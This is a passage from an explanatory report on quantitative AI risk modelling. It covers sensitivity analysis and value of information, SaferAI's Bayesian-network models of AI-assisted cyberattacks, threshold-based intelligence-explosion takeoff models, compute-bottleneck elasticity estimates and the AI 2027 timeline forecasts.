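| First-order Sobol index | 91% | 6% |
| Total-order Sobol index | 94% | 9% |
| Borgonovo's delta | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley effect | 93% | 7% |

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) gives two advantages of Shapley effects: they are never negative, and they add up to 100 per cent even if the inputs are correlated. But they can hide why an input gets credit. When the safeguards' failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ always move together, each gets 50 per cent, although p₂ has much less influence on the result. Because they are dependent, learning either one would remove all uncertainty about the result. In the example with X₁ and X₂, each also gets 50 per cent, but this is because the two inputs interact, and learning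 X₁ alone would not reduce the uncertainty at all. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists this inability to separate interaction from dependence as a limitation of the method.

When inputs are correlated, an input that has no influence on the result can still have a positive Shapley effect. If a modeller added a third variable that always equalled p₁ but didn't appear in the formula, its Shapley effect would be as large as that of p₁. This could badly mislead someone who wants to know which input to change, rather than which to learn more about.

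### The expected value of information

In their companion methodology, Murray and colleagues suggest that risk models can guide the choice of AI evaluations by showing where the uncertainty is largest. But reducing the largest uncertainty isn't always the most useful thing to do, because the new information may not change anyone's decision. The expected value of information takes the decision into account:

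value of learning X = (lowest expected loss if one decides now) − (average of the lowest expected loss once X is known).

Suppose the catastrophe in the two-safeguard example would cost $100 billion, and a government can prevent it for $24 billion. The expected loss without prevention is $25 billion, so a government that only wants to minimise expected losses should pay. If it could learn p₁ first, it would pay if p₁ were 0.9 and accept an expected loss of $5 billion if p₁ were 0.1. Its average loss would fall from $24 billion to $14.5 billion, so learning p₁ is worth $9.5 billion. By the same calculation, learning p₂ is worth $2 billion.

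Now suppose prevention costs $50 billion. The government shouldn't pay for it, and learning p₁ wouldn't change that, because the expected loss would still be at most $45 billion. Learning p₁ is therefore worth nothing, even though it would remove 91 per cent of the variance. Learning both inputs is worth $1 billion, because there is a one in four chance that both are high, in which case prevention would save a net $4 billion.

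The ranking can also reverse. Suppose the government can't prevent the catastrophe outright but can replace the second safeguard, at no cost, with one known to fail half the time. It would want to make the replacement if p₂ were 0.6 but not if p₂ were 0.4. Learning p₂ before deciding would cut the average probability of catastrophe from 25 to 22.5 per cent, which is worth $2.5 billion. Learning p₁ is worth nothing, because p₁ doesn't affect which second safeguard is better.

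These figures are upper limits, since research rarely reveals an input's exact value. The calculation also needs a list of options and a loss for each outcome. A company deciding whether to run another safety test may be able to supply these, but people disagree about how to value the loss of humanity's future almost as much as they disagree about how likely it is.

### How the ranges affect the ranking

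All these measures depend on the ranges and distributions that the modeller gives the inputs. The formula p₁ × p₂ is symmetric, so the first safeguard dominates the example only because its range is wider.

| Possible values | p₁ alone | p₂ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁: 0.1 or 0.9; p₂: 0.4 or 0.6 | 91% | 6% | 4% |
| p₁: 0.1 or 0.9; p₂: 0.1 or 0.9 | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| p₁: 0.45 or 0.55; p₂: 0.4 or 0.6 | 20% | 79% | 1% |

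When an overconfident expert gives too narrow a range for an input, a sensitivity analysis makes that input look unimportant. If the whole panel is wrongly certain about the same input, the analysis will direct research away from the input that needs it most. An input with a fixed value always gets a sensitivity index of zero. In the model of Bostrom's and Goertzel's disagreement, for example, three of the six probabilities were set to 1, so a sensitivity analysis could not have shown that they mattered.

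Newman and colleagues compared seven methods of sensitivity analysis on three environmental models, two of rivers and one of crops. The methods mostly agreed on which inputs mattered, but the choice of input ranges was critical. Some combinations of inputs to the crop model produced plants with an implausible amount of leaf, so the team adjusted the ranges until this stopped happening. An AI modeller could similarly check, for example, for draws in which one company spends more on computing than the world economy produces.

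Newman and colleagues also describe a "sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis", which other researchers had proposed. The modeller collects the ranges used in different published studies, draws a set of them at random, calculates the sensitivity indices, and repeats this many times. If the same input ranks first almost every time, the ranking is robust to the choice of ranges. Newman and colleagues found too little relevant literature to do this for their own models. Most AI risk models probably have the same problem, but a modeller could at least repeat the analysis with the ranges doubled and halved.

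Which inputs matter most also depends on the exact question. In the two-safeguard model, p₁ alone determines whether the risk exceeds 20 per cent, so its first-order index for that question is 100 per cent. The risk exceeds 50 per cent only when both safeguards are at their worst, and for that threshold p₁, p₂ and their interaction each account for a third of the variance.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

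In December 2025, SaferAI published one of the most detailed attempts to apply these methods to AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, ranging from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. In each scenario, the expected annual damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attempt.

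The probability of success is itself a chain of steps, each conditional on the one before, much like Carlsmith's premises.

Each scenario is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend on it. Every variable has a probability distribution for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. The network starts from an AI system's results on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench (a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities). Those results affect the steps and the other factors, which together determine the damage. Because a more capable AI system can raise many factors at once, the network captures some of the correlation between them.

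Experts gave a best guess and a range for each factor, following the IDEA protocol. Murray and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction, to each probability estimate. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they used a variant called the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6.

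This step matters because an expert's best guess is usually the value they consider most likely, which can be far from the mean. Suppose an expert considers 200 the most likely number of attackers, and the fitted limits are 100 and 1,200. The mean is then 350. If three of the factors had distributions of this shape, multiplying the best guesses would give less than a fifth of the true expected damage.

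To combine the experts, the simulation repeatedly picks one at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This avoids the main problem with Froolow's mixed chains because it keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. But once the simulation has picked an expert and the benchmark results, it still draws each factor independently, so it misses cases where one expert might be wrong about several factors for the same reason.

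#### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each scenario took a lot of work, because each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so the human experts covered only one, on extortion of small companies. For the others, the team simulated five experts by giving a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) descriptions of different professional backgrounds. One human expert reviewed the results for implausible numbers.

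The team compared the simulated and human experts on the scenario that both had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Such gaps multiply, so two factors that are each 70 per cent lower make the total 11 times lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

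The shapes of the distributions differed too. In the human experts' results, the mean increase in risk was above the upper quartile, so more than three-quarters of the draws were below the mean. Most of the expected damage therefore came from a minority of very bad draws. The simulated experts disagreed less and produced much thinner tails, perhaps because five descriptions given to one language model don't produce five distinct opinions. Neither group's answers have been checked against actual damage, so it's unclear which group is more accurate. But a model that uses simulated experts probably understates how uncertain human experts are.

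Narrow ranges can change the direction of a result. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI, but in the other two it was lower. Murray and colleagues attribute the two lower estimates partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the ranges those experts gave. The estimates for a world without AI often had wide, lopsided ranges, which the simulated experts replaced with narrower, more symmetric ones. In the example above, lowering the upper limit from 1,200 to 300 attackers cuts the mean from 350 to 200, although the best guess stays the same.

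#### What drove the results

Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to explain the *increase* in damage due to AI, not the uncertainty about that increase. They worked with logarithms because the factors multiply. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the probability of success, damage would rise eightfold, with one-third of the credit going to the number of attackers and two-thirds to the probability of success. No factor was consistently the largest contributor across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest.

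The analysis used Borgonovo's delta to measure how much each of the four factors contributed to the uncertainty in total damage. All four contributed to a similar degree, and learning any one of them would not have explained the spread. Delta was a reasonable choice because drawing all the factors from one expert at a time makes them correlated, which would have made Sobol indices hard to interpret.

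The finding is less informative than it looks. A product of several very uncertain factors often has no dominant input, as the six-step chain showed. The sampling method may also have made the factors look more alike. If one expert gives high numbers for everything, a high number of attackers makes it more likely that the draw came from that expert, and so that the other factors are high too. The delta for the number of attackers includes the effects of those other factors as well as its own. Also, a language model supplied the ranges in eight of the nine scenarios, and its ranges for quantities seem too narrow, at least judged against those of the human experts. Wider ranges might well have made the quantities more important than the probability of success.

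Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but consider the results useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. Even using them to set priorities among the four factors seems optimistic until someone has repeated the analysis with human experts' ranges.

#### An outdated state of the art

The study's "state of the art" dated from October 2025, when the best results it used were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it was tested on, in every attempt, and that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, had broken into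 its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

The factors that depend on Cybench are now in the setting that Murray and colleagues call "saturated", in which AI can do all the benchmark's tasks. In October 2025 that setting was a forecast. The human experts' estimates had the heaviest tails in this setting, so they were least sure about the part of the model that now applies.

The network's highest setting for a benchmark is saturation. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached the top of Cybench by April, when AISI found that it could break into a small, weakly defended computer network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a much better defended one. If they also score 100 per cent on Cybench, the risk network rates them as no more dangerous than Claude Mythos Preview on every factor tied to that benchmark. Sensitivity indices would not reveal this problem, because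 they only measure variation within the range the risk network allows.

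## Takeoff models whose answer turns on a threshold

Many takeoff models predict whether software progress will keep accelerating by itself or fade. In the simplest models, the answer depends only on whether r, the returns to software research, is above or below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so a small change in the evidence can reverse the answer while hardly changing how much progress the model predicts for the next few years.

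### Why the threshold is at one

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and the stock of computers stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers. But easy discoveries run out, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. If each doubling of cumulative research doubles efficiency r times, then doubling efficiency once requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).

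Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, with twice as many researchers to do it. Compared with the previous doubling, it takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.9, it needs 2.16 times as much and takes 1.08 times as long. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

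The table adds up these times, taking the first doubling as one unit.

| r | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 14.5 | 45.8 | never |
| 0.99 | 5.1 | 10.3 | 21.4 | never |
| 1.07 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.6 |
| 1.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take 6.3 units of time if r is 1.2, which counts as an explosion, and 14.5 if r is 0.9, which doesn't, a difference of only a factor of 2.3. The classification also changes between 0.99 and 1.07, but ten doublings take only about a quarter longer at 0.99. The gap becomes large only after more doublings, and a millionfold improvement (20 doublings) takes more than five times as long at 0.9 as at 1.2.

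In the last column, the times add up to a finite total whenever r exceeds 1, so the formula implies infinite progress by a fixed date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Modellers usually treat it as a sign that the equation stops applying before that date, for example because of physical limits.

Even if r were known precisely, the speed of an explosion would still be uncertain. The formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they make it 2^λ times as fast, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses central estimates of about 1.39 for r and 1.40 for λ, taken from Chan and colleagues' paper on automated AI research. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17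 months. With the same r, they would take 21 months if λ were 1, and 28 months if researchers duplicated so much of one another's work that λ were 0.5.

### Estimates on both sides of one

Over a period of steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used such figures to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli compares their range with earlier and later estimates, including one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden for computer vision and one by Ege Erdil and colleagues for computer chess. Two more estimates come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), by Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI.

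| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

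Four of the six ranges include values on both sides of 1, though the ranges are not all of the same kind (Ho and Whitfill's are 90 per cent intervals and Tadepalli's is a 95 per cent one). Chess has the best data on output, because chess programs have had ratings for decades, and it has the lowest central estimate. That is some evidence for a low r, though chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

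Ho and Whitfill are frank about how much their own numbers depend on what counts as research. For the 1.89, they used published papers on language processing as a proxy for research input. Papers miss work that spills over from elsewhere, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which drew heavily on computer vision. They also tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power since late 2022. In natural-log units, in which 0.69 a year means doubling every year, computing grew at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. They gave computing about two-thirds of the weight and put software progress at 1.1, so

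r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96.

The same two researchers can thus estimate r for the same technology at 1.89 or 0.96, depending on the measure they use. The second measure also has a spillover problem, because OpenAI uses academic research too. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate of r.

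The condition r > 1 assumes that extra automated researchers are just as useful without extra computing power for their experiments. If computing power for experiments instead contributes two-thirds of research input and labour one-third, doubling the number of researchers multiplies effective research by only 2^(1/3), a 26 per cent increase. The threshold for an explosion then rises from 1 to 3, and Ho and Whitfill point out that none of their estimates of r exceeds it.

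### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model has two thresholds, one for efficiency and one for capability, and the returns on both must exceed 1.

The efficiency returns are the growth rate of AI's efficiency on a fixed set of tasks, divided by the growth rate of research input:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

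The capability returns are harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, let alone a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, and makes four adjustments:

1. Only part of the horizon's growth counts, because some of it came from more computing power, which an explosion in software alone can't rely on. The software share is 46 per cent.
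2. A "tail index" converts a longer horizon into automated work. It measures how quickly the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer. At the central value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to humans.
3. The result is divided by 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The easier it is to make up for slow human tasks with fast automated ones, the less those human tasks hold up research.
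4. As with efficiency, the final step is to divide by the growth rate of research input.

With the central values, this gives 1.93 × 0.46 × 1.31 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5. Even if automated labour were unlimited, those tasks would limit how much research could be done, but each doubling raises that limit about elevenfold.

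| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency progress, per year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth in research staff, per year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth in time horizon, per year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

(The three growth rates are in natural-log units.)

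Both conditions hold at the central values, and the model predicts an explosion. But at least one condition fails in about half of Tadepalli's 200,000 random draws.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency was the tighter condition in 80 per cent of draws. The 49 per cent, again, is not the probability of an explosion.

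The smaller of the two returns had a median of 0.99 but was 1.07 at the central values, so two reasonable summaries of one model fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between the two figures, and the doubling times above support that view.

The capability returns fell more, from 3.45 at the central values to a median of 2.01, because the ranges for the tail index and the elasticity extend much further below their central values than above them. The capability returns are still about 1.4 if either one is at the bottom of its range and everything else is at its central value, but they fall to about 0.5 if both are at the bottom.

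#### Where the uncertainty comes from

Efficiency progress is the most influential input, with a first-order Sobol index of 45 per cent. An explosion almost never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but happened in 85 per cent of draws in the fastest fifth.

Learning any one of the other inputs would remove much less of the variance: 11 per cent for staff growth, 2 per cent each for the tail index and the elasticity, 1 per cent for software's share and almost nothing for the time horizon. These add up to 16 per cent, but learning all five together would remove 24 per cent because some of them interact. The reduction from learning only efficiency progress and the reduction from learning only the other five add up to 69 per cent of the variance.

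The remaining 31 per cent is interaction between efficiency progress and the other five inputs. For example, if efficiency progress is 0.9, the efficiency condition holds when research staff grow at 0.8 a year but fails when they grow at 1.0, so knowing only one of the two rates doesn't settle the answer. Such interactions are common when the output is yes or no, because an input affects a draw only if it moves the result across the threshold. This is also why the time horizon, which supplies the main new data in Tadepalli's study, has almost no influence on the outcome. The capability condition usually holds by a wide margin, and the horizon's range is narrow.

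Tadepalli concludes from the narrow margin on efficiency that a regulator could rule out an explosion in the model by holding the efficiency returns at or below 1. At the central estimate, this means lowering them by about 6 per cent. But in the basic formula, cutting the returns from 1.07 to 1 lengthens the time for ten doublings from 8.2 units to 10. The regulator would prevent an explosion as the model defines it, but a thousandfold improvement would still happen and would take about a fifth longer.

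### What the 49 per cent rests on

The most influential input, efficiency progress, is a weighted average of four published rates: 1.17 a year from the falling price of running language models, 0.99 from the computing power needed to train them, 0.92 from computer vision, and 0.09 from a study of past innovations. From that study, Tadepalli uses only the small part of the gain that did not depend on the scale of training. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first rate, which comes closest to measuring the quantity used in the model, and a sixth to each of the others.

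That choice is reasonable, but so are others, and the estimate is close enough to the threshold that the averaging rule can determine the answer, as it can with experts' probabilities. With equal weights, the average falls to 0.79 and the central estimate of efficiency returns falls to 0.92, so the model no longer predicts an explosion. Keeping Tadepalli's weights but taking a geometric mean gives returns of 0.83, and using the first rate alone gives 1.36.

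The range for efficiency progress, 0.42 to 2.02, also leaves out the lowest of the four rates it is built on. Tadepalli averaged the uncertainty reported within each source but didn't add the disagreement between them. Suppose each draw instead picked a source at random, with the same weights, and then sampled from that source's range. By a rough calculation, the efficiency condition would hold in about 57 per cent of draws, compared with 56 per cent in Tadepalli's simulation. So the omission has little effect on the share of draws above the threshold.

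A bigger problem is what the 0.09 represents. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger, and much of the rest from better data. Hardware stays fixed during a software intelligence explosion, so gains that depend on ever-larger training runs might not continue. If only the 0.09 a year continued, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1. Averaging can't settle whether that is the right number, because that depends on how software progress works.

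The other half of the ratio depends on whose research is counted. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading laboratories. The top of the range, 1.15, comes from including computing power for experiments. The bottom has no separate evidence behind it and simply mirrors the top around the central value. Tadepalli also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 per cent a year, or 0.21 in log units, which would raise the efficiency returns to about 4.4. That measure is probably too broad, since much of that staff does little to improve leading models, but it shows how much the result depends on which staff the modeller counts.

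Tadepalli also draws the six inputs independently, reasoning that they come from unrelated data, but their true values could still be related. Faster efficiency progress might well go with faster growth in AI capability, which would make the two conditions hold together more often. The effect is limited. If the efficiency condition still holds in 56 per cent of draws and the capability condition in 85 per cent, both must hold in at least 41 per cent and can hold in at most 56 per cent. Correlation could also change those two shares, but the efficiency share would change only modestly. A correlation of 0.5 between efficiency progress and staff growth would raise it from 56 to about 58 per cent.

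The capability estimate is further from the threshold but rests on weaker data. The tail index of 1.31 comes from just 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. Including tasks that take more than one hour lowers it to 0.52. No estimate exists for the elasticity between research tasks, so Tadepalli borrows a value from a model of economic growth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* provides the nearest direct evidence, but it concerns substitution between labour and computing power, and its results range from no substitution to easy substitution.

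Some assumptions stay the same in every draw, so the simulation can't measure their influence. The model assumes constant elasticities, so a given percentage improvement in technology always brings the same percentage gain in efficiency and always automates the same fraction of the remaining human work. AI therefore never automates research completely, and the easiest gains never run out faster than they did in the past. The model also treats AI that outperforms the best human at a task as only more efficient at it, which leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about what to research.

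The missing limit on experiments probably matters most. If computing power had the two-thirds share that Ho and Whitfill assume, the efficiency returns would have to exceed 3 for an explosion to occur. The 95 per cent interval in Tadepalli's simulation ends at 2.52, so an explosion would be rare instead of happening in 49 per cent of the draws. That result is therefore not robust to a structural change that many researchers consider plausible. The finding that efficiency progress deserves better measurement is more robust, because a modeller would still need to know how far the efficiency returns fall short of the higher threshold.

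### An infinite average wait

Li and colleagues prove that, if r might be arbitrarily close to 1, the average wait for an explosion is infinite even if a modeller avoids the yes-or-no question by assuming that one will happen.

The reason is that the time until the equation reaches infinity is inversely proportional to how far r exceeds 1. Suppose this excess, x, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the wait is 1/x years. The median wait is two years. There is a one in ten chance of waiting more than 10 years, a one in a hundred chance of more than 100, and so on. Waits of 10 to 100 years add 2.3 years to the average, and so does every further tenfold range, so the average is infinite even though every wait is finite.

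The theorem applies to any continuous distribution for r with positive density at 1. The published ranges that straddle 1 naturally lead to such distributions. Li and colleagues fit one to a 90 per cent interval of 0.727 to 2.094, which matches Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision. The fitted distribution gives a 74 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten.

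Uncertainty about r makes the average wait infinite, but randomness in when discoveries arrive has a much milder effect. Li and colleagues model progress as separate improvements that arrive at random, more often as software gets better. If r is known to be 1.39 and each improvement doubles the software's quality, the wait averages 19 months, with a 90 per cent chance of falling between about 10 and 32. If each improvement adds only 1 per cent, the random delays nearly cancel out and the range narrows to 15.5 to 17.9 months.

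A modeller could get a finite average by ruling out values of r just above 1, but the average would then depend on the width of the excluded band. In this illustration, it rises by about 20 months each time the band becomes ten times narrower, while the median hardly moves. An average explosion date is therefore a poor summary of this type of model, and a median reported with the chance of a long delay is much more stable.

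The result also depends on measuring the time to infinite progress. If r exceeds 1, every later doubling is faster than the first, so ten doublings take at most ten times as long as the first, however close r is to 1. The average time to reach any finite level of capability is therefore finite if the average time for the first doubling is finite. The theorem is a reason to be wary of extrapolating the equation to infinite progress, but it gives little reason to expect powerful AI to arrive late.

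Observers may not be able to tell which side of the threshold applies until late in the process. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the initial pace of progress, sees every improvement as it arrives and has to distinguish steady exponential growth from an explosion with r of 1.39. To keep the chance of mistaking either one for the other at or below 5 per cent, the observer needs to see nine improvements if each doubles the software's quality. These take 17.3 months on average, leaving an average of 1.7 months before the equation reaches infinity. If each improvement adds 1 per cent, the observer needs 130, but they arrive within 6.6 months, leaving about ten months. Real observers know much less than this one. An explosion with r closer to 1 would also take more improvements to detect, though it would leave more time.

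### A feedback loop that takes time

The condition r > 1 also depends on the form of the equation. The simplest models assume the pace of progress is proportional to a fixed power of the software's quality. Ord gives a slightly different case, in which the number of AI researchers grows at a rate proportional to that number times its logarithm. Growth is then faster than any exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time.

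In equations where progress is continuous, this middle ground is narrow. It becomes the normal case once each round of the feedback loop takes time, because AI has to design, train and deploy a successor before the successor can contribute. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any period, so finite improvements can't add up to infinite progress by a fixed date, however large they are. Infinite progress by a fixed date requires the rounds to shrink quickly enough that their total length stays finite. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years, but rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on have a total that grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could make the rounds arbitrarily short.

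By the strict definition, a fixed delay therefore rules out an explosion, whatever the value of r. But progress may still be extremely fast. Li and colleagues calculate that if r is 1.39 and new software takes three months to start contributing to research, the total number of doublings doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. Software that had doubled 40 times would have doubled about 80 times in total half a year later. Growth this fast would still worry anyone concerned about losing control of AI, even though it isn't technically an explosion.

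Widening the model can have the opposite effect, because an r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration only if software research is the only feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between research sectors and from higher economic output to research funding. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years.

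## Takeoff forecasts under different equations

Replacing a takeoff model's equations can move its forecast further than changing any one input.

### One dataset, two elasticities

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu asked how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. They collected figures on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 company-years. In their basic equation, research effort is

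F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is computing power for research, L is labour, γ sets their relative importance and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Nobody can observe F, but a company that buys its research as cheaply as possible reveals σ through its response to prices:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/c) + constant,

where w is the wage and c is the price of computing power. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to computing power and the company then uses 2 per cent more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. The estimate from the data is 2.58, so labour and computing power replace each other easily.

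The alternative equation replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading model, E = xK/T, where T is the computing power used to train models and x is a fixed allowance for learning from smaller experiments. The idea is that research on bigger models needs bigger experiments, so the same computing power allows fewer useful experiments each year. This adds (1−σ) ln T to the price equation and lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

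A hypothetical example shows how the same behaviour can lead to both answers. Suppose wages double, the price of computing power falls to a quarter, staff numbers grow fivefold, and computing power for both research and training grows a thousandfold. Labour is now eight times as expensive relative to computing power, and companies use 200 times as much computing power per researcher. This large shift to the cheaper input gives a σ of ln 200/ln 8, or about 2.5.

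But a full-size experiment now needs 1,000 times as much computing power, and each unit of computing power costs a quarter as much, so the experiment costs 250 times as much. Labour has become 125 times cheaper relative to experiments, yet the number of experiments per researcher has fallen only to a fifth of what it was. Companies have switched to labour only slightly, so σ is ln 5/ln 125, or one-third.

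If labour and computing power have equal weights and computing power is fixed, a thousand times as much labour would raise research effort about 330-fold if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 2.58, but only 1.4-fold if it were one-third.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ with computing power | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
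| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate price effects | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the right-hand column, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though only by about one standard error, while the other estimates in its column are above it. Still, none of these changes moves an estimate as far as switching equations does.

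It isn't clear which equation is better. Adding T to the equation with total computing power changed σ, which shouldn't have happened if that equation were correct. But the frontier-experiments equation relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That makes E the same for every company in every year, so the estimate effectively comes from changes in staff numbers alone. They warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

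Records that separate computing power used for research from computing power used for training would help most, especially from periods when the two grew at different rates. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. A company could, for example, give similar teams different computing budgets and compare their progress. It would also help to know whether AI systems are getting better at predicting full-size results from small experiments. If they are, x is rising, and computing power is less of a bottleneck than a σ near zero suggests.

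### A curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. One of the models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizon to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could match a company's best programmers while working 30 times faster and in many copies. With median inputs, the model gave September 2028 if the horizon kept doubling at regular intervals, and January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the last (superexponential growth).

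In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal objected to the project's models at length, and thought most of the objections still applied after an update that June. Much of the critique concerned the superexponential curve, according to *The practical value of flawed models*, whose author had also found the curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero when running the code.

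The trouble with such a curve is that the starting point hardly affects the forecast. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take only 60 months. Starting from a horizon of four hours, AI reaches tasks that take a person ten working years after about 44 months. Starting from 15 milliseconds, roughly a million times shorter, it reaches them after 58 months. If every doubling took six months, the shorter starting horizon would delay this by about ten years instead of 14 months.

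Critics made this comparison with the project's own model. One of the modellers replied that they had chosen the strength of the curve based on the current horizon, and would have thought a strong bend much less likely if the starting horizon were shorter. The project's main argument for the curve is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some point. That is a good reason to expect a bend eventually, but it does little to help estimate when the bend will start or how sharp it will be.

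Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to fix most of them. They stood by their central claim that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also defended using judgement to adjust fitted curves and considered their model the "least bad" one available.

### Why the forecast moved by up to five years

In December 2025 the project replaced its April model with the AI Futures Model. Its median inputs put the superhuman coder in December 2031, which is more than three years later than the old model's regular curve and five years later than its superexponential one. The project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

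| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Computing power for experiments added to the model | 1 year |

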